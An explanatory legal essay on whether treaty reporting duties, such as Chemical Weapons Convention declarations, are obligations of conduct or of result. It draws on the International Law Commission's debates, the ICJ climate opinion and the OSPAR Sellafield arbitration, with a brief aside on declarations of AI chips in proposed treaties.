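# Obligations of Conduct and Obligations of Result in Treaty Reporting Duties

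## What a treaty declaration is and the two kinds of duty behind it

A declaration is a statement of facts that a treaty requires a state to submit to the other parties or to a treaty body. Many treaties require declarations about matters such as which facilities a state runs, how much of a substance its industry makes, and what crosses its borders. Governments rarely hold these facts themselves, so they collect figures from companies and report the total. An error in one company's stock records can therefore end up in the state's declaration.

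Whether a wrong figure breaches the treaty depends on what the state promised. If it promised a correct figure, which lawyers call an obligation of result, the wrong figure is itself the breach. An obligation of conduct is a promise to do its best to get the figure right, so someone must also show that the state did less than its best.

### One figure, from the storeroom to the inspector

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients in schedules. Every year, each party declares to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body in The Hague, how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical the country as a whole made or traded.

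The declared figure starts at a plant. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) give an example in which three areas of one site produce 50, 30 and 45 units of a Schedule 2 chemical, and the company has to report 125. If a clerk forgets the third area, the company reports 80. If the tanks hold a mixture and the clerk counts its full weight instead of the scheduled chemical's share, the figure is too high.

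The company then enters its total on an electronic form called the company return, which is signed by someone who can vouch for the figure. British law requires the return to be full and accurate. It is an offence to miss the deadline without a reasonable excuse or to knowingly give false information. A company that makes an honest arithmetic error has not knowingly given false information, regardless of how the error affects the state's position under the treaty. The form also introduces a small inaccuracy by design, because the government asks for quantities in tonnes to two significant figures, so 125 tonnes becomes 130.

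The returns go to the UK National Authority, a government office that deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). The office must send the national total to the OPCW by the end of March; the UK government sent its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025. The total can omit a whole company if the office does not know that the company handles the chemical. To guard against this, the British form asks each company to name its UK suppliers and customers.

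Thresholds cause a subtler error. For many Schedule 2 chemicals, a country has to declare its exports only if the national total exceeds one tonne in the year. A ministry that applies the threshold to each company separately leaves out the small exporters. In an example from the OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022), one state declares exports of 1.2 tonnes while its trading partner declares imports of 2.6 tonnes. The missing 1.4 tonnes were exported by companies that each fell below the threshold.

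That example also shows how the OPCW can find an error without sending anyone to a plant. Exporter and importer report the same trade, so its staff can lay the two declarations side by side. Often the two do not match, which, as the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) points out, makes the trade harder to track. The OPCW sorts the causes by whether they oblige a state to amend its declaration:

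| Cause of the mismatch | Where it enters | Amended declaration? |
|---|---|---|
| Typing mistake, litres for kilograms, kilograms for tonnes, or a comma that means a decimal point in one country and thousands in another | Company return or ministry | Yes |
| Mix-up of two chemicals | Company | Yes |
| Weight of a whole mixture instead of the scheduled chemical in it | Company | Yes |
| Cargo through a free port without the authorities' knowledge | Customs | Yes, once the state identifies the shipment |
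| Threshold per company instead of per country | Ministry | No |
| Departure in December, arrival in January | Between the two states | No |
| No error found on a second check | Unknown | No |

Oddly, the OPCW lists the threshold mistake among the causes that need no amendment, even though it tells states that a 2002 decision of the parties requires them to add up the figures for all companies before applying the threshold. The OPCW can therefore knowingly keep on file a figure that departs from the rules. This is an administrative choice about paperwork, not a ruling that the figure complied with the treaty.

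Small errors can also survive a correction. In another of the OPCW's examples, State A declares exports to State B of 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical, and State B declares imports of 20. State A checks its records and finds that 20 of its 55 tonnes were triethanolamine, the next chemical on the list. It must amend its declaration for both chemicals, which reduces the gap for methyldiethanolamine from 35 tonnes to 15. The OPCW pursues Schedule 3 differences only above 30 tonnes, so the remaining 15 tonnes go unexplained.

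The OPCW calls drafting errors one of the most frequent causes of mismatches. But the OPCW secretariat's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017) names differences in national rules and data collection as the most common causes of mismatches in the 2015 figures. Some ministries get their data from companies, others from customs officials, licences or end users. Two careful ministries can therefore report different numbers for the same shipment, and a mismatch alone does not show whether either number is wrong, or which one.

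In the last step, OPCW inspectors visit plant sites that states have declared and check what they find against the declaration. They do not visit every company that contributed to the national total, and the UK government tells companies that supplying data for it does not automatically make them subject to inspection. An inspector's count can also be wrong. A declaration covers a past year, but the inspector sees the tanks on one day and has to work back through the company's own records of production and shipment. A mistake in those records can reappear in the inspector's figure.

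Proposals for treaties on artificial intelligence rely on a similar chain, with specialised computer chips in place of chemicals. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most existing chips to enter such a regime through declarations states make on joining. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that large computing providers report the location of their data centres to domestic regulators, with inspections to check the reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have authorities compare declared clusters with records of where chips went.

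*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared" to mean self-reported, and starts from nuclear inspectors' distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one. A declaration is correct if the items on it are as stated, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Completeness is harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. If a state declared fewer chips than an outside estimate suggested, either the declaration or the estimate could be wrong.

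### What the claimant has to show

A courier who undertakes to deliver a parcel by noon has failed if it is not there by then, whatever route the van took. A doctor undertakes to treat a patient with proper care but does not guarantee recovery. If the patient gets worse, the doctor has failed only if the treatment fell below that standard of care.

An obligation of result is a duty to bring about a stated outcome, and the state is in breach if the outcome is missing, however hard it tried. A treaty that requires every party to enact the same uniform law imposes this kind of obligation. An obligation of conduct is a duty to use all available means towards an outcome, and the state is in breach only if its effort falls short of due diligence, the standard of care that a judge applies. The European Court of Human Rights has read the duty to protect peaceful demonstrations as an obligation of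 conduct, because a government can take reasonable measures but cannot guarantee that no one will disrupt a march.

One treaty can contain both kinds of duty. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice treated the duty to prepare and communicate a national climate plan as an obligation of result, and the duty to carry out the plan as an obligation of conduct.

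In the earlier example, a site made 125 tonnes but reported 80. If the state repeated that error in its declaration and the clause imposes an obligation of result, another party can establish a breach by showing that the declared figure differs from the true one by more than any rounding or margin the treaty allows. The true figure may be very hard to find, but the ministry's checks do not affect whether there was a breach.

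Under an obligation of conduct, the same two numbers are not enough to prove a breach. The claimant must also show that the ministry failed to do what a diligent ministry would have done, perhaps comparing the return with last year's or with the company's sales. Most of the evidence for this is in the ministry's own files. The choice between the two duties therefore matters most when a figure is plainly wrong and nobody outside the government can find out why. A claimant can win such a case under an obligation of result but may well lose it under an obligation of conduct.

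Conversely, a ministry that checks nothing, forwards whatever companies send, and happens to declare the right total has met an obligation of result. It may still have breached an obligation of conduct, since the International Law Commission (2007) notes that some duties are breached by a failure to take precautions, even if no harm follows. An obligation of conduct regulates how a government runs its reporting system, which an obligation of result does not, so it is not simply a weaker version of the other.

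### The clause and the general law of breach

The reporting clause sets the duty, but the consequences of breaking it come mostly from the general law of state responsibility, which applies to treaties of every kind unless the parties have agreed on special consequences. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that codifies international law, stated these rules in its Articles on State Responsibility, adopted with a commentary in 2001. Lawyers call the treaty clause a primary rule and the general rules on breach and its consequences secondary rules. Roberto Ago, who laid out the project's basic structure, insisted on separating the definition of an obligation from the question of whether a state has violated it. He also used the words "conduct" and "result" in a different sense of his own.

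Under the Articles, a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means legally treating an act or omission as the state's own. It covers the acts of ministries and other state organs but not, as such, those of private companies. A ministry's submission of a declaration is therefore an act of the state, even though the company return it is based on is not.

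The Articles define a breach only as an act of a state that is "not in conformity with what is required of it by that obligation". The Commission deliberately laid down no general rule on whether states answer for any wrong outcome or only for a lack of diligence, and it declined to presume either. The standard depends on the primary rule, so the Articles alone are not enough to decide the case of the missing 45 tonnes.

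The Articles do not require damage for every wrong, because the Commission rejected it as a general requirement. This removes one obstacle for the claimant, since a wrong declaration often causes the other parties no loss that they could put a price on. Where states have promised each other a particular performance, failure to perform already infringes the other side's right, unless the clause itself makes harm part of the duty.

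Three other issues are often confused with breach: fault, force majeure and seriousness. A state can breach a treaty without fault, meaning an intention to harm or deceive, unless the clause makes intention part of the duty. Force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control that makes performance materially impossible, can excuse a failure to perform, but not if the state's own neglect caused the situation. The law of treaties, chiefly article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention, determines whether a breach is serious enough to let another party suspend or end the treaty. A state can owe reparation for a far less serious breach.

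A judge of a wrong declaration has to answer three questions, and the order matters because each answer fixes what the next one is about:

1. What does the clause demand: a correct figure, and correct to within what margin, or a diligent effort to produce one?
2. Did the state meet that demand, on the evidence of the true quantity or of the ministry's work?
3. If it did not, what does it owe the other parties, from a corrected declaration to full reparation for any injury the breach caused?

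## The International Law Commission's two meanings of conduct and result

"Conduct" and "result" have two meanings in international law, and some obligations of conduct in one sense are obligations of result in the other. The meaning used in the courier and doctor examples comes from French private law. From 1977 to 1999, the International Law Commission's draft articles on state responsibility used the same words for a different distinction, devised by Roberto Ago. Anyone who reads a text from those years in the French sense can mistake a strict reporting duty for a lenient one, or the reverse.

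### The French distinction

Lawyers usually credit the distinction to René Demogue, a French professor of private law, who set it out in the 1920s in a treatise on obligations. Two articles of the French Civil Code seemed to conflict over what a creditor had to prove. One judged performance by the care of a sensible householder, so the creditor had to show carelessness. The other held a debtor liable for any failure to perform unless the debtor could show an outside cause. The articles are consistent if some promises create an *obligation de moyens* (obligation of means) and others an *obligation de résultat* (obligation of result). International lawyers mostly write "conduct" where Demogue wrote "means".

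In 1936 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, held that a doctor's obligation is one of means, so a patient who sues has to prove poor care. Injured railway passengers had less to prove, because French courts read the ticket as a promise to deliver them unharmed, and the injury itself was proof that the railway had broken that promise.

The distinction is less universal than this history suggests. According to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2571st meeting* (1999), the German member Bruno Simma said that it had no place as such in German law outside labour contracts. Emmanuel Addo of Ghana added that it did not exist in the common law at all. Many of the lawyers who worked with Ago's draft may not have had the French original in mind. Simma remarked that Ago's reversal of the distinction had gone unnoticed for years, and suggested that the Commission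 take comparative law more seriously.

### Ago's draft articles

Ago, an Italian jurist, was the Commission's Special Rapporteur on state responsibility, which meant that he studied the topic and proposed texts on it. The International Law Commission (1978) published two of the resulting articles in the report on its 1977 session. Draft article 20 covered obligations "requiring the adoption of a particular course of conduct", and draft article 21 covered those "requiring the achievement of a specified result".

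Under article 20, a state that owes a particular course of conduct is in breach as soon as it behaves otherwise. Under article 21, a state that owes a specified result may choose its own means and is in breach only if those means fail to achieve the result. Ago sorted duties by how much freedom the treaty leaves the state, whereas Demogue had sorted them by who bears the risk that honest effort fails.

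The two classifications give opposite results for the rules on embassies. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the host state's police may not enter an embassy without consent, and the host must take all appropriate steps to protect the building from intruders. By Ago's test, the ban on entry is an obligation of conduct because the treaty specifies exactly what the police must not do. Protection is an obligation of result because the host decides whether to post guards, build a fence or close the street. A French lawyer would reverse both labels, because the police can always comply with the ban by staying out, but no government can guarantee that a mob will never get through.

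Ago's scheme was meant to determine when a breach occurs. An observer can tell at once whether a state has performed an act that a treaty prescribes. If the treaty leaves the means open, however, the observer may have to wait, since a state that starts badly may still reach the required outcome another way. The second paragraph of article 21 therefore provided that, where an obligation allowed a state to achieve the result, or an equivalent one, by later action, the state committed a breach only if that later action also failed.

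A year later the Commission added draft article 23, on obligations to prevent a given event. It treated prevention as another kind of result, where the state chooses its means and is in breach only if the event happens. According to the commentary, the duty was less than absolute, and a state that had done what it reasonably could would not be responsible for the event, although the article read alone looks like a guarantee that the event will not happen. The Commission therefore labelled as "result" a duty that Demogue would have called one of means.

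### One reporting clause under both schemes

Suppose a treaty says that "each party shall submit by 1 March a list of its facilities". Ago would have called this an obligation of conduct, because the treaty specifies the act and the date and leaves the state no choice. In the civil-law sense it is an obligation of result, because the state fails to meet it if the treaty body does not have the list by 1 March, however hard the responsible ministry worked.

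Ago's and Demogue's schemes give the duty opposite labels, but it is strict under both. A government that files late might mix the two by citing a text from the 1980s that classes the clause as an "obligation of conduct" and then arguing that its officials did their best. That argument gives Ago's label the consequence it has in Demogue's scheme, and neither scheme supports the conclusion.

Other reporting clauses sort differently:

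| Clause | Ago's classification | Civil-law sense |
|---|---|---|
| Submit by 1 March a list of facilities | Conduct | Result |
| Pass a law that obliges every producer to file a company return | Conduct | Result |
| Ensure, by means of the state's own choice, that the declared figures are correct | Result | Result |
| Take all appropriate measures to obtain correct figures from companies | Result | Conduct |

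The difference in the last row could decide a case. Suppose a company hides part of its stock so well that no reasonable check would have found it, and the ministry declares too little. In the civil-law sense, the state has met its obligation because it took appropriate measures. On the literal wording of article 21, the state is in breach because the means it chose did not produce a correct figure. Negotiators who wrote "all appropriate measures" are unlikely to have wanted that outcome.

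Neither classification settles what "a list of its facilities" must contain. A state might send its list on time but leave out one plant. Another party could argue that an incomplete list is not a list of the state's facilities, so the strict duty covers the contents as well as the date. The state could answer that the clause contains no word such as "complete" or "accurate". This dispute over the clause's meaning must be resolved before either classification can be applied.

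### Could a later correction undo the breach?

The second paragraph of article 21 is obscure, but it matters for declarations because states often amend them. It also drew the sharpest criticism of any part of Ago's work when the Commission returned to the draft in the late 1990s.

Ago's approach was hard to apply to human rights because it implied that a state could arbitrarily detain someone, pay compensation later, and count the payment as an equivalent result, with no breach. James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who had become Special Rapporteur in 1997, found this unacceptable. He told the 1999 meeting that a violation of a human right remains a violation even if the state pays compensation. Even Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao of India, who wanted to keep the paragraph, agreed with him on that point.

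Crawford thought the paragraph shifted between two ideas. The first, which he rejected, was that a state's later conduct could retroactively undo a breach. The second was that a state is not in breach before its time to act has come, provided it puts things right in the meantime. He said the second idea was true but did not need an article.

Constantin Economides of Greece gave an example in support of the paragraph. A state promises its neighbour a fixed quantity of water from an international river, reduces the flow, and then makes up the difference from another river. Economides saw no responsibility there. The example is fair, although it seems to depend on what the neighbour bargained for. The state may have kept its promise if the agreement was only about the quantity of water, but not if the neighbour needed that particular river in that season for its fish or barges.

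If the state files the facility list on 10 February with one plant missing and adds the plant on 20 February, before the deadline, nobody would find a breach. If it adds the plant on 20 March, after the deadline, and the clause requires a complete list, on Crawford's reasoning the breach began when the deadline passed. The correction affects only what the state still owes.

Ago's scheme gives the same answer for the list, which is an obligation of conduct, so the state gets no second chance to comply. The answer could differ for the clause in the third row of the table, which requires the state to ensure correct figures by means of its own choice. If the treaty also had a procedure for amendments, a government could argue that the procedure "allows" it to achieve the result later, so a wrong figure is not a breach until the government fails to correct it. A government can still make a version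 of that argument today, but it now has to find support in the wording of its own treaty.

### The argument over deletion

Crawford's second report, which the Commission debated in May 1999, recommended dropping articles 20, 21 and 23. It also offered a single shorter article for members who hesitated to drop them, in square brackets, which usually mark text still in doubt.

Pierre-Marie Dupuy, a French international lawyer, had just published a criticism of Ago's classification in the *European Journal of International Law*. Robert Rosenstock of the United States quoted its conclusion to the meeting that the classification was "at one and the same time, too rigid and too approximate". Both complaints apply to reporting clauses. The classification is too rigid for a duty that mixes a fixed act with an open-ended effort, as when a treaty sets a filing date but leaves the method of data collection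 to each government. It is too approximate because it sets no standard for how specific a prescribed act must be to count as "conduct". Crawford had come to think that "particular" in article 20 was a poor translation of the French *spécifiquement déterminé*, "specifically determined", and complained that a great deal depended on those few words.

Dupuy also proposed new names, "obligation to endeavour" and "obligation to achieve". He argued that they might help to identify when a breach begins, and Simma asked Crawford to comment on the suggestion. The names were not widely adopted, although they would have ended the confusion with Ago's terms, since a duty to file a list by 1 March is clearly not an obligation to endeavour.

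Crawford's main argument was that the primary rule determines whether a duty is one of conduct or of result, and the Commission had undertaken to codify only secondary rules. Articles 20 and 21 did not help anyone decide which class a clause belongs to. Once a judge had worked that out by reading the clause, article 20 added only that a state breaches a duty to act in a certain way by acting in another way. Simma observed that anyone with common sense could deduce this, and Crawford called the article logically void.

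He had also looked hard for courts that relied on the distinction and found little. His main example was the ELSI case of 1989, a dispute between the United States and Italy over an American-owned factory in Sicily. Judge Stephen Schwebel used articles 20 and 21 in a dissent, but the majority decided the case without them. Schwebel and Ago, a judge in the ELSI majority, had both sat on the Commission's Drafting Committee in 1977, when it worked on those articles.

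Several members were unwilling to let the articles go. Their reasons differed, and some were better than others:

- Sreenivasa Rao argued that obligations of conduct let others hold a state to account before any harm occurs. He also thought that a reference to means protected developing countries, which do not all have equal resources for reaching a required result.
- Peter Tomka of Slovakia accepted that the consequences of breach would probably be the same for both classes. But judges and governments might need to classify a duty to know when a state had breached it.
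- Guillaume Pambou-Tchivounda of Gabon saw tacit recognition of the distinction in treaties on the sea, the environment and diplomacy, and asked for a wider search before the Commission gave it up.
- Economides worried about a misunderstanding. Many governments believed that an obligation of conduct could never make them responsible, and he wanted to warn them that a lack of due diligence could.

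Crawford replied to Sreenivasa Rao that if deletion changed what poorer countries owed, the Commission must not delete. But he said the articles did not classify any actual obligation or settle whether a state's resources mattered to its performance. Those points depended on each treaty. The reply seems right. Any protection for a country with a small ministry and no chemists will come from the wording of the reporting clause, which article 20 would not have changed.

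Tomka's point holds up better, because it concerns the distinction's usefulness. Even members who favoured deletion agreed that the distinction can help a reader understand a duty. Simma called its value cognitive rather than normative, meaning that it helps lawyers think about a rule without being a rule itself. He wanted to move it from the articles to the commentary. Rosenstock found the distinction useful for some obligations and useless for others, and he was astonished to hear someone argue for keeping an article because it had no consequences.

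The meeting of 12 May ended without a decision. The Drafting Committee later sided with Crawford and removed the three articles. Economides had suggested, as a small compromise, mentioning in the general article on breach that the type of obligation makes no difference. A trace of that idea remains in the final text.

### What the 2001 commentary kept

Article 12 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which defines a breach, covers every obligation "regardless of its origin or character". Only the word "character" remains in the text from two decades of work on classification. In its commentary, the International Law Commission noted that lawyers commonly distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result, and that doing so may help establish when a breach has occurred. But it added that the distinction does not cover every obligation and has no specific or direct consequences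 under the Articles themselves.

The Commission illustrated this with *Colozza v. Italy*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1985. An Italian court had tried Giacinto Colozza in his absence and sentenced him to six years in prison. He had received no actual notice of the trial, and once he learned of the conviction he could not get a court to rehear the case. He complained that Italy had denied him a fair hearing. The European Court said that states have wide discretion in organising their courts, and that its task was to decide whether they had achieved the result the European Convention on Human Rights calls for.

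The Convention's requirement of an opportunity to be tried in person looks like an obligation of result, and the Commission read it as one. The Court examined whether the remedies in Italian law were effective and what more Italy could have done to secure the right in practice, although a mechanical application of the label would have required it only to note that Colozza did not get that opportunity. The Commission concluded that the label had not decided the case.

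This is a reason not to assume that, when a declaration is wrong, an obligation of result always limits the inquiry to whether the figure was correct. But the result in *Colozza* was an effective opportunity to be heard, and nobody can judge whether an opportunity was effective without looking at what the state provided. A judge can compare a declared quantity with the true amount without looking at the ministry's efforts. *Colozza* is more relevant to a clause with a flexible standard, such as a duty to provide "adequate" or "sufficient" information.

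The final text also kept a provision on prevention in Article 14, which deals with the duration of breaches. Under Article 14(3), a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. In its commentary, the Commission said such duties usually require a state to take reasonable or necessary measures, without guaranteeing that the event will not happen. A claimant must therefore show both that the event occurred and that the state failed to take those measures.

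This distinction separates two reporting clauses that look alike. If a treaty obliges a state to prevent companies from filing false returns, a state whose ministry is careless has not yet breached it as long as every company happens to file honestly. The same carelessness may already be a breach if the treaty obliges the state to maintain a system for checking returns.

In 2001 the Commission also finished a set of articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm or reduce the risk of it. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes this as an obligation of conduct, a duty to make best efforts with no guarantee of success. Under Ago's classification it would have been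 an obligation of result, because the state selects the measures. The Commission had therefore returned to Demogue's meaning in its own drafting by 2001.

### Due diligence on the Commission's programme

The 1999 decision left open what an obligation of conduct requires, because that was a matter for primary rules. The Commission took up a large part of that question on 30 May 2025, when it added "Due diligence in international law" to its programme of work and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, as Special Rapporteur.

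Ridings (2025) presented *Due Diligence in International Law* to the legal advisers of the Council of Europe that September. In the nineteenth century, lawyers treated due diligence as a separate duty that each sovereign owed its neighbours. Scholars later came to see it mainly as a standard of conduct attached to some other obligation. Ridings regards it as accepted that due diligence is an obligation of conduct and not of result. But because the standard varies with a state's means and circumstances, some people took it for "soft law" that left governments free to do as they liked. Economides had a similar worry in 1999.

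Ridings raised several questions that bear directly on declarations, including whether due diligence and obligations of conduct always go together and which treaty language triggers a duty of diligence. Her account of the International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion shows why the wording is hard to read. She notes that the Court treated the duty to prepare and communicate a national climate plan as one of result, but also required states to exercise due diligence over the plan's contents. A declaration could similarly involve a strict duty to file it and a duty of care over its figures.

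The remaining question is whether due diligence reintroduces fault as a condition of responsibility. The Articles on State Responsibility do not make fault a general condition, but a judge who asks whether a ministry was diligent is asking something close to whether it was negligent. The two positions are compatible if the clause itself requires care. Carelessness is then the breach, and the claimant need not prove anything more about the state's state of mind. On this view, diligence is part of the primary rule. According to *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (Oyarzábal, 2026), most states that addressed the matter in the climate proceedings took this view.

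Ridings's first report (A/CN.4/792) is dated 4 March 2026. According to the outline in the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law*, it reviews material from the late nineteenth century onwards and the Commission's own earlier work, identifies issues for later study, and discusses possible forms for the final product. According to UNIDIR, the report acknowledges that the legal character of due diligence is unclear and proposes to look for elements common to all fields. The Commission debated the report in July 2026 and adopted its annual report for the session on 30 July. The documents listed for the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* include a draft chapter on due diligence but no draft provisions that treaty negotiators could use.

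In the debate on 6 July, Mario Oyarzábal doubted that general principles would be easy to extract. Much of the detailed practice comes from environmental law, where the duty is to prevent serious cross-border harm, and he warned that moving it into general international law could distort it. He recalled that a study group of the International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, had stopped work on the subject because it could not find a method that worked across fields. The caution applies to reporting duties too, because a wrong figure in a declaration may harm nobody, which would leave a test based on the risk of harm with little to measure.

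Oyarzábal also discussed what he called a paradox in Ridings's report, that due diligence appears to aim at a result but operates as a standard of conduct. When a ministry checks company returns, for example, whether its checks were good enough depends on their purpose, which is to produce a correct total. To that extent, the result is part of the standard. But the total alone does not show whether the ministry was diligent.

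In Oyarzábal's view, the paradox disappears once the primary rule establishes what diligence requires in the context, because performing that conduct then becomes the relevant result. A court that decides whether the state met the standard therefore answers both questions.

Oyarzábal's answer works well for a clause that sets out definite steps. If a treaty requires the ministry to compare each company return with the previous year's and to query any large change, the comparison is itself a result, and the ministry either made it or did not. In such cases the answer comes close to Ago's old idea of conduct as a specific prescribed act. The duty is correspondingly strict, so a ministry that skipped the comparison cannot defend itself by showing that it tried hard in other ways.

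It helps less with a clause that asks only for "all appropriate measures". A judge then has to decide which steps were appropriate before treating any conduct as a result, and most of the argument will be about that decision. The convergence also does not cover the accuracy of the declared figure. A ministry may take every required step and still report 80 tonnes instead of 125. It would then have achieved the relevant result in Oyarzábal's sense, even though the other parties had the wrong number.

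## How courts decide which kind of duty a reporting clause imposes

Courts decide whether a reporting clause imposes an obligation of conduct or of result by interpreting its words, its context and the treaty's purpose, without a set formula. The main decisions concern reporting duties in the abstract, or information that a government withheld or never sent. None settled whether a state breaches a treaty merely by declaring 80 tonnes when the true figure is 125, so any answer has to draw on the courts' reasoning in related cases.

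### Emissions inventories and climate plans

The emissions inventory is the closest thing in these cases to a declaration of quantities. Under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, every party must develop, periodically update and publish a national count of the greenhouse gases it emits and removes from the air, and make that count available to the other parties.

In paragraph 203 of its climate opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice classed the inventory duties, and the duty to communicate information about a state's implementation of the treaty, as obligations of result. It classed the duty to cooperate on cleaner technology as an obligation of conduct because the treaty asks only for best efforts. The Court added that the inventory duties also prescribe means that are "specifically determined", the expression behind Ago's draft article 20. Ago would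 therefore have classed the inventory duty as an obligation of conduct, like the duty to provide the facility list due on 1 March, without making it any less strict.

Paragraphs 235 and 236 deal with the plans that states submit under the 2015 Paris Agreement, which the treaty calls nationally determined contributions. The obligations of result include preparing, communicating and maintaining a plan, entering it in a public register, accounting for it afterwards and sending a new one every five years. A state that omits any of these steps is in breach.

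A government does not comply simply by sending a document with the right title. In paragraph 208, on the duty of developed countries to adopt climate policies, the Court said that adopting a policy "as a mere formality" does not discharge an obligation of result, because the policy must be able to achieve the required goal. The Court applied the same reasoning to national plans in paragraph 236, so their content also counts towards compliance.

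The Court described the distinction as useful but "not necessarily an impermeable one", since some duties have features of both kinds and some treaty provisions fit neither label well. It also denied that either kind is automatically more onerous. Each provision has to be read on its own terms, and Crawford had taken a similar position in 1999.

### What the climate opinion leaves open about wrong figures

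Suppose a country publishes its inventory on time but leaves out a tenth of its methane. Paragraph 203 covers developing, updating, publishing and making available inventories. The Court did not say anywhere in its discussion of inventories that an inaccurate figure is itself a breach.

It can credibly be argued that the duty to submit a complete inventory is an obligation of result. The Convention asks for an inventory of *all* the greenhouse gases it covers, and a list with a gap does not meet that requirement. The Court's remarks about empty formality support this reading because they rule out the defence that a state need only file something.

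But those remarks do not extend to accuracy. The Court asked whether a policy was able to achieve its goal, and an inventory with one wrong entry may still let the other parties follow a country's emissions. The Court also applied a due diligence standard to the content of national plans, requiring states to do their utmost to make each plan as ambitious as possible. If the same standard applies to inventories, a state that prepares its inventory carefully has complied even if it publishes a wrong figure.

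The analogy between plans and inventories is weak, though. A plan is a choice about the future, so there is no true plan to check it against. An inventory describes emissions that have already happened, as a chemical declaration describes last year's production. A court may judge a plan's ambition by the state's diligence because it has little else to go on, but it need not judge a reported quantity that way.

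The Convention's reference to method may be a better guide. Parties must compile their inventories "using comparable methodologies" that they agree among themselves. Governments estimate most emissions rather than measuring them at every chimney, for instance by multiplying the fuel burned by a standard factor. The correct entry is then arguably the one that the agreed method produces, even if the real emissions were somewhat higher. On this view, a ministry delivers the result if it applies the method correctly, including the right factor. The argument is weaker for stocks of a chemical, which are easier to count, but a treaty can still define the declared figure by a method. The British form, for example, rounds to two significant figures.

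The parties often set reporting methods in later decisions rather than in the treaty. According to the Court, such a decision can bind states where the treaty provides for that, and can also serve as an agreed interpretation of the treaty if it expresses the parties' agreement in substance. The 2002 decision that chemical-weapons parties should add up the figures for all companies before applying the threshold might therefore help to show what a correct declaration is, even though the OPCW does not ask a state that gets this wrong to amend its declaration.

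The opinion mentions accuracy in one passage, which cites the Paris Agreement's requirement that parties account for their plans in a way that promotes accuracy, completeness and consistency, and avoids counting the same reduction twice. The Court cited this requirement only to show that states are not free to put whatever they like in a plan. "Promotes" is also a weak verb, since a state can promote accuracy and still get a figure wrong.

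The opinion is also advisory, so it binds no state, and the judges had no particular country's inventory before them. Its weight comes from the Court's standing and the judges' unanimity. The American Society of International Law counts it as only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in nearly 80 years. A later tribunal is likely to follow the opinion on the duty to file, but would have no ruling to follow on wrong figures.

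### Ireland's request for the redacted reports

Ireland and the United Kingdom argued about the two kinds of duty in *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention*, a Permanent Court of Arbitration case that ended in an award on 2 July 2003. The OSPAR Convention is a 1992 treaty that protects the north-east Atlantic from pollution.

British Nuclear Fuels, wholly owned by the British state, had built a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea coast, to turn plutonium and uranium from spent fuel into new reactor fuel. European law required the government to show that the plant's benefits justified the radiation it would cause. Between 1997 and 2001, British authorities held five public consultations and hired two consulting firms to examine the business case. They published both firms' reports with the commercially sensitive parts removed. The process paused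 in 1999, when the company discovered that someone had falsified measurements of fuel pellets at a demonstration facility, but the award did not depend on those measurements.

Ireland opposed the plant and wanted the full reports. In May 2000 it invoked Article 9 of the Convention. The British government refused that October, citing commercial confidentiality, and Ireland went to arbitration in June 2001.

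Article 9(1) provides that states "shall ensure that their competent authorities are required to make available" certain information within two months to anyone who makes a reasonable request. The United Kingdom argued that this obliged it only to have a suitable law on access to information, which it had enacted in 1992. In its view, if an official wrongly refused a request under that law, the applicant could go to the British courts, but the refusal did not breach the treaty. Ireland replied that Article 9(1) imposed an obligation of result, and that the required result was disclosure.

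Two of the three arbitrators, Gavan Griffith and Lord Mustill, agreed with Ireland. They compared the verbs used across the Convention and found that the drafters had deliberately varied how strict the duties were. Some provisions require states to "take all possible steps", others to establish programmes or collect information, and a few to "ensure" something. They placed "shall ensure" at the mandatory end and saw no sign that the drafters had chosen it loosely. They thought that reading it as a duty to set up a system would add a limit that the text does not contain. Article 9(3), on grounds for refusal, refers expressly to national legal systems, which weakened the argument that Article 9(1) did so implicitly.

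The majority also relied on the law of state responsibility, which treats the way a state's authorities answer requests as the state's own conduct. A government that promises other governments a domestic system is responsible to them for both the system's design and how its officials run it. The majority concluded that the treaty required the state to actually disclose the information.

The chairman, Michael Reisman, disagreed. In his declaration he printed Article 9(1) with a line through the words "ensure that their competent authorities are required to", and observed that Ireland's reading would work just as well without them, although a treaty interpreter should give every word some effect. He also pointed to the two-month limit. Arbitration between states takes years, so he found it odd that the drafters would send individual refusals there. On his reading, the only international question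 was whether British law met the standards in Article 9(1), and Ireland had not claimed that it fell short.

Reisman reads the duty more narrowly than the majority does, but he still treats it as an obligation of result, because a state that tried hard to pass an adequate law and failed would be in breach. The arbitrators disagreed about whether the result the United Kingdom had promised was a law or the disclosure itself. A clause on company returns can be ambiguous in the same way. If a treaty says that each party "shall ensure that producers are required to file accurate returns", a government can argue that it has complied once the legal requirement exists, even if the producers then file inaccurate returns.

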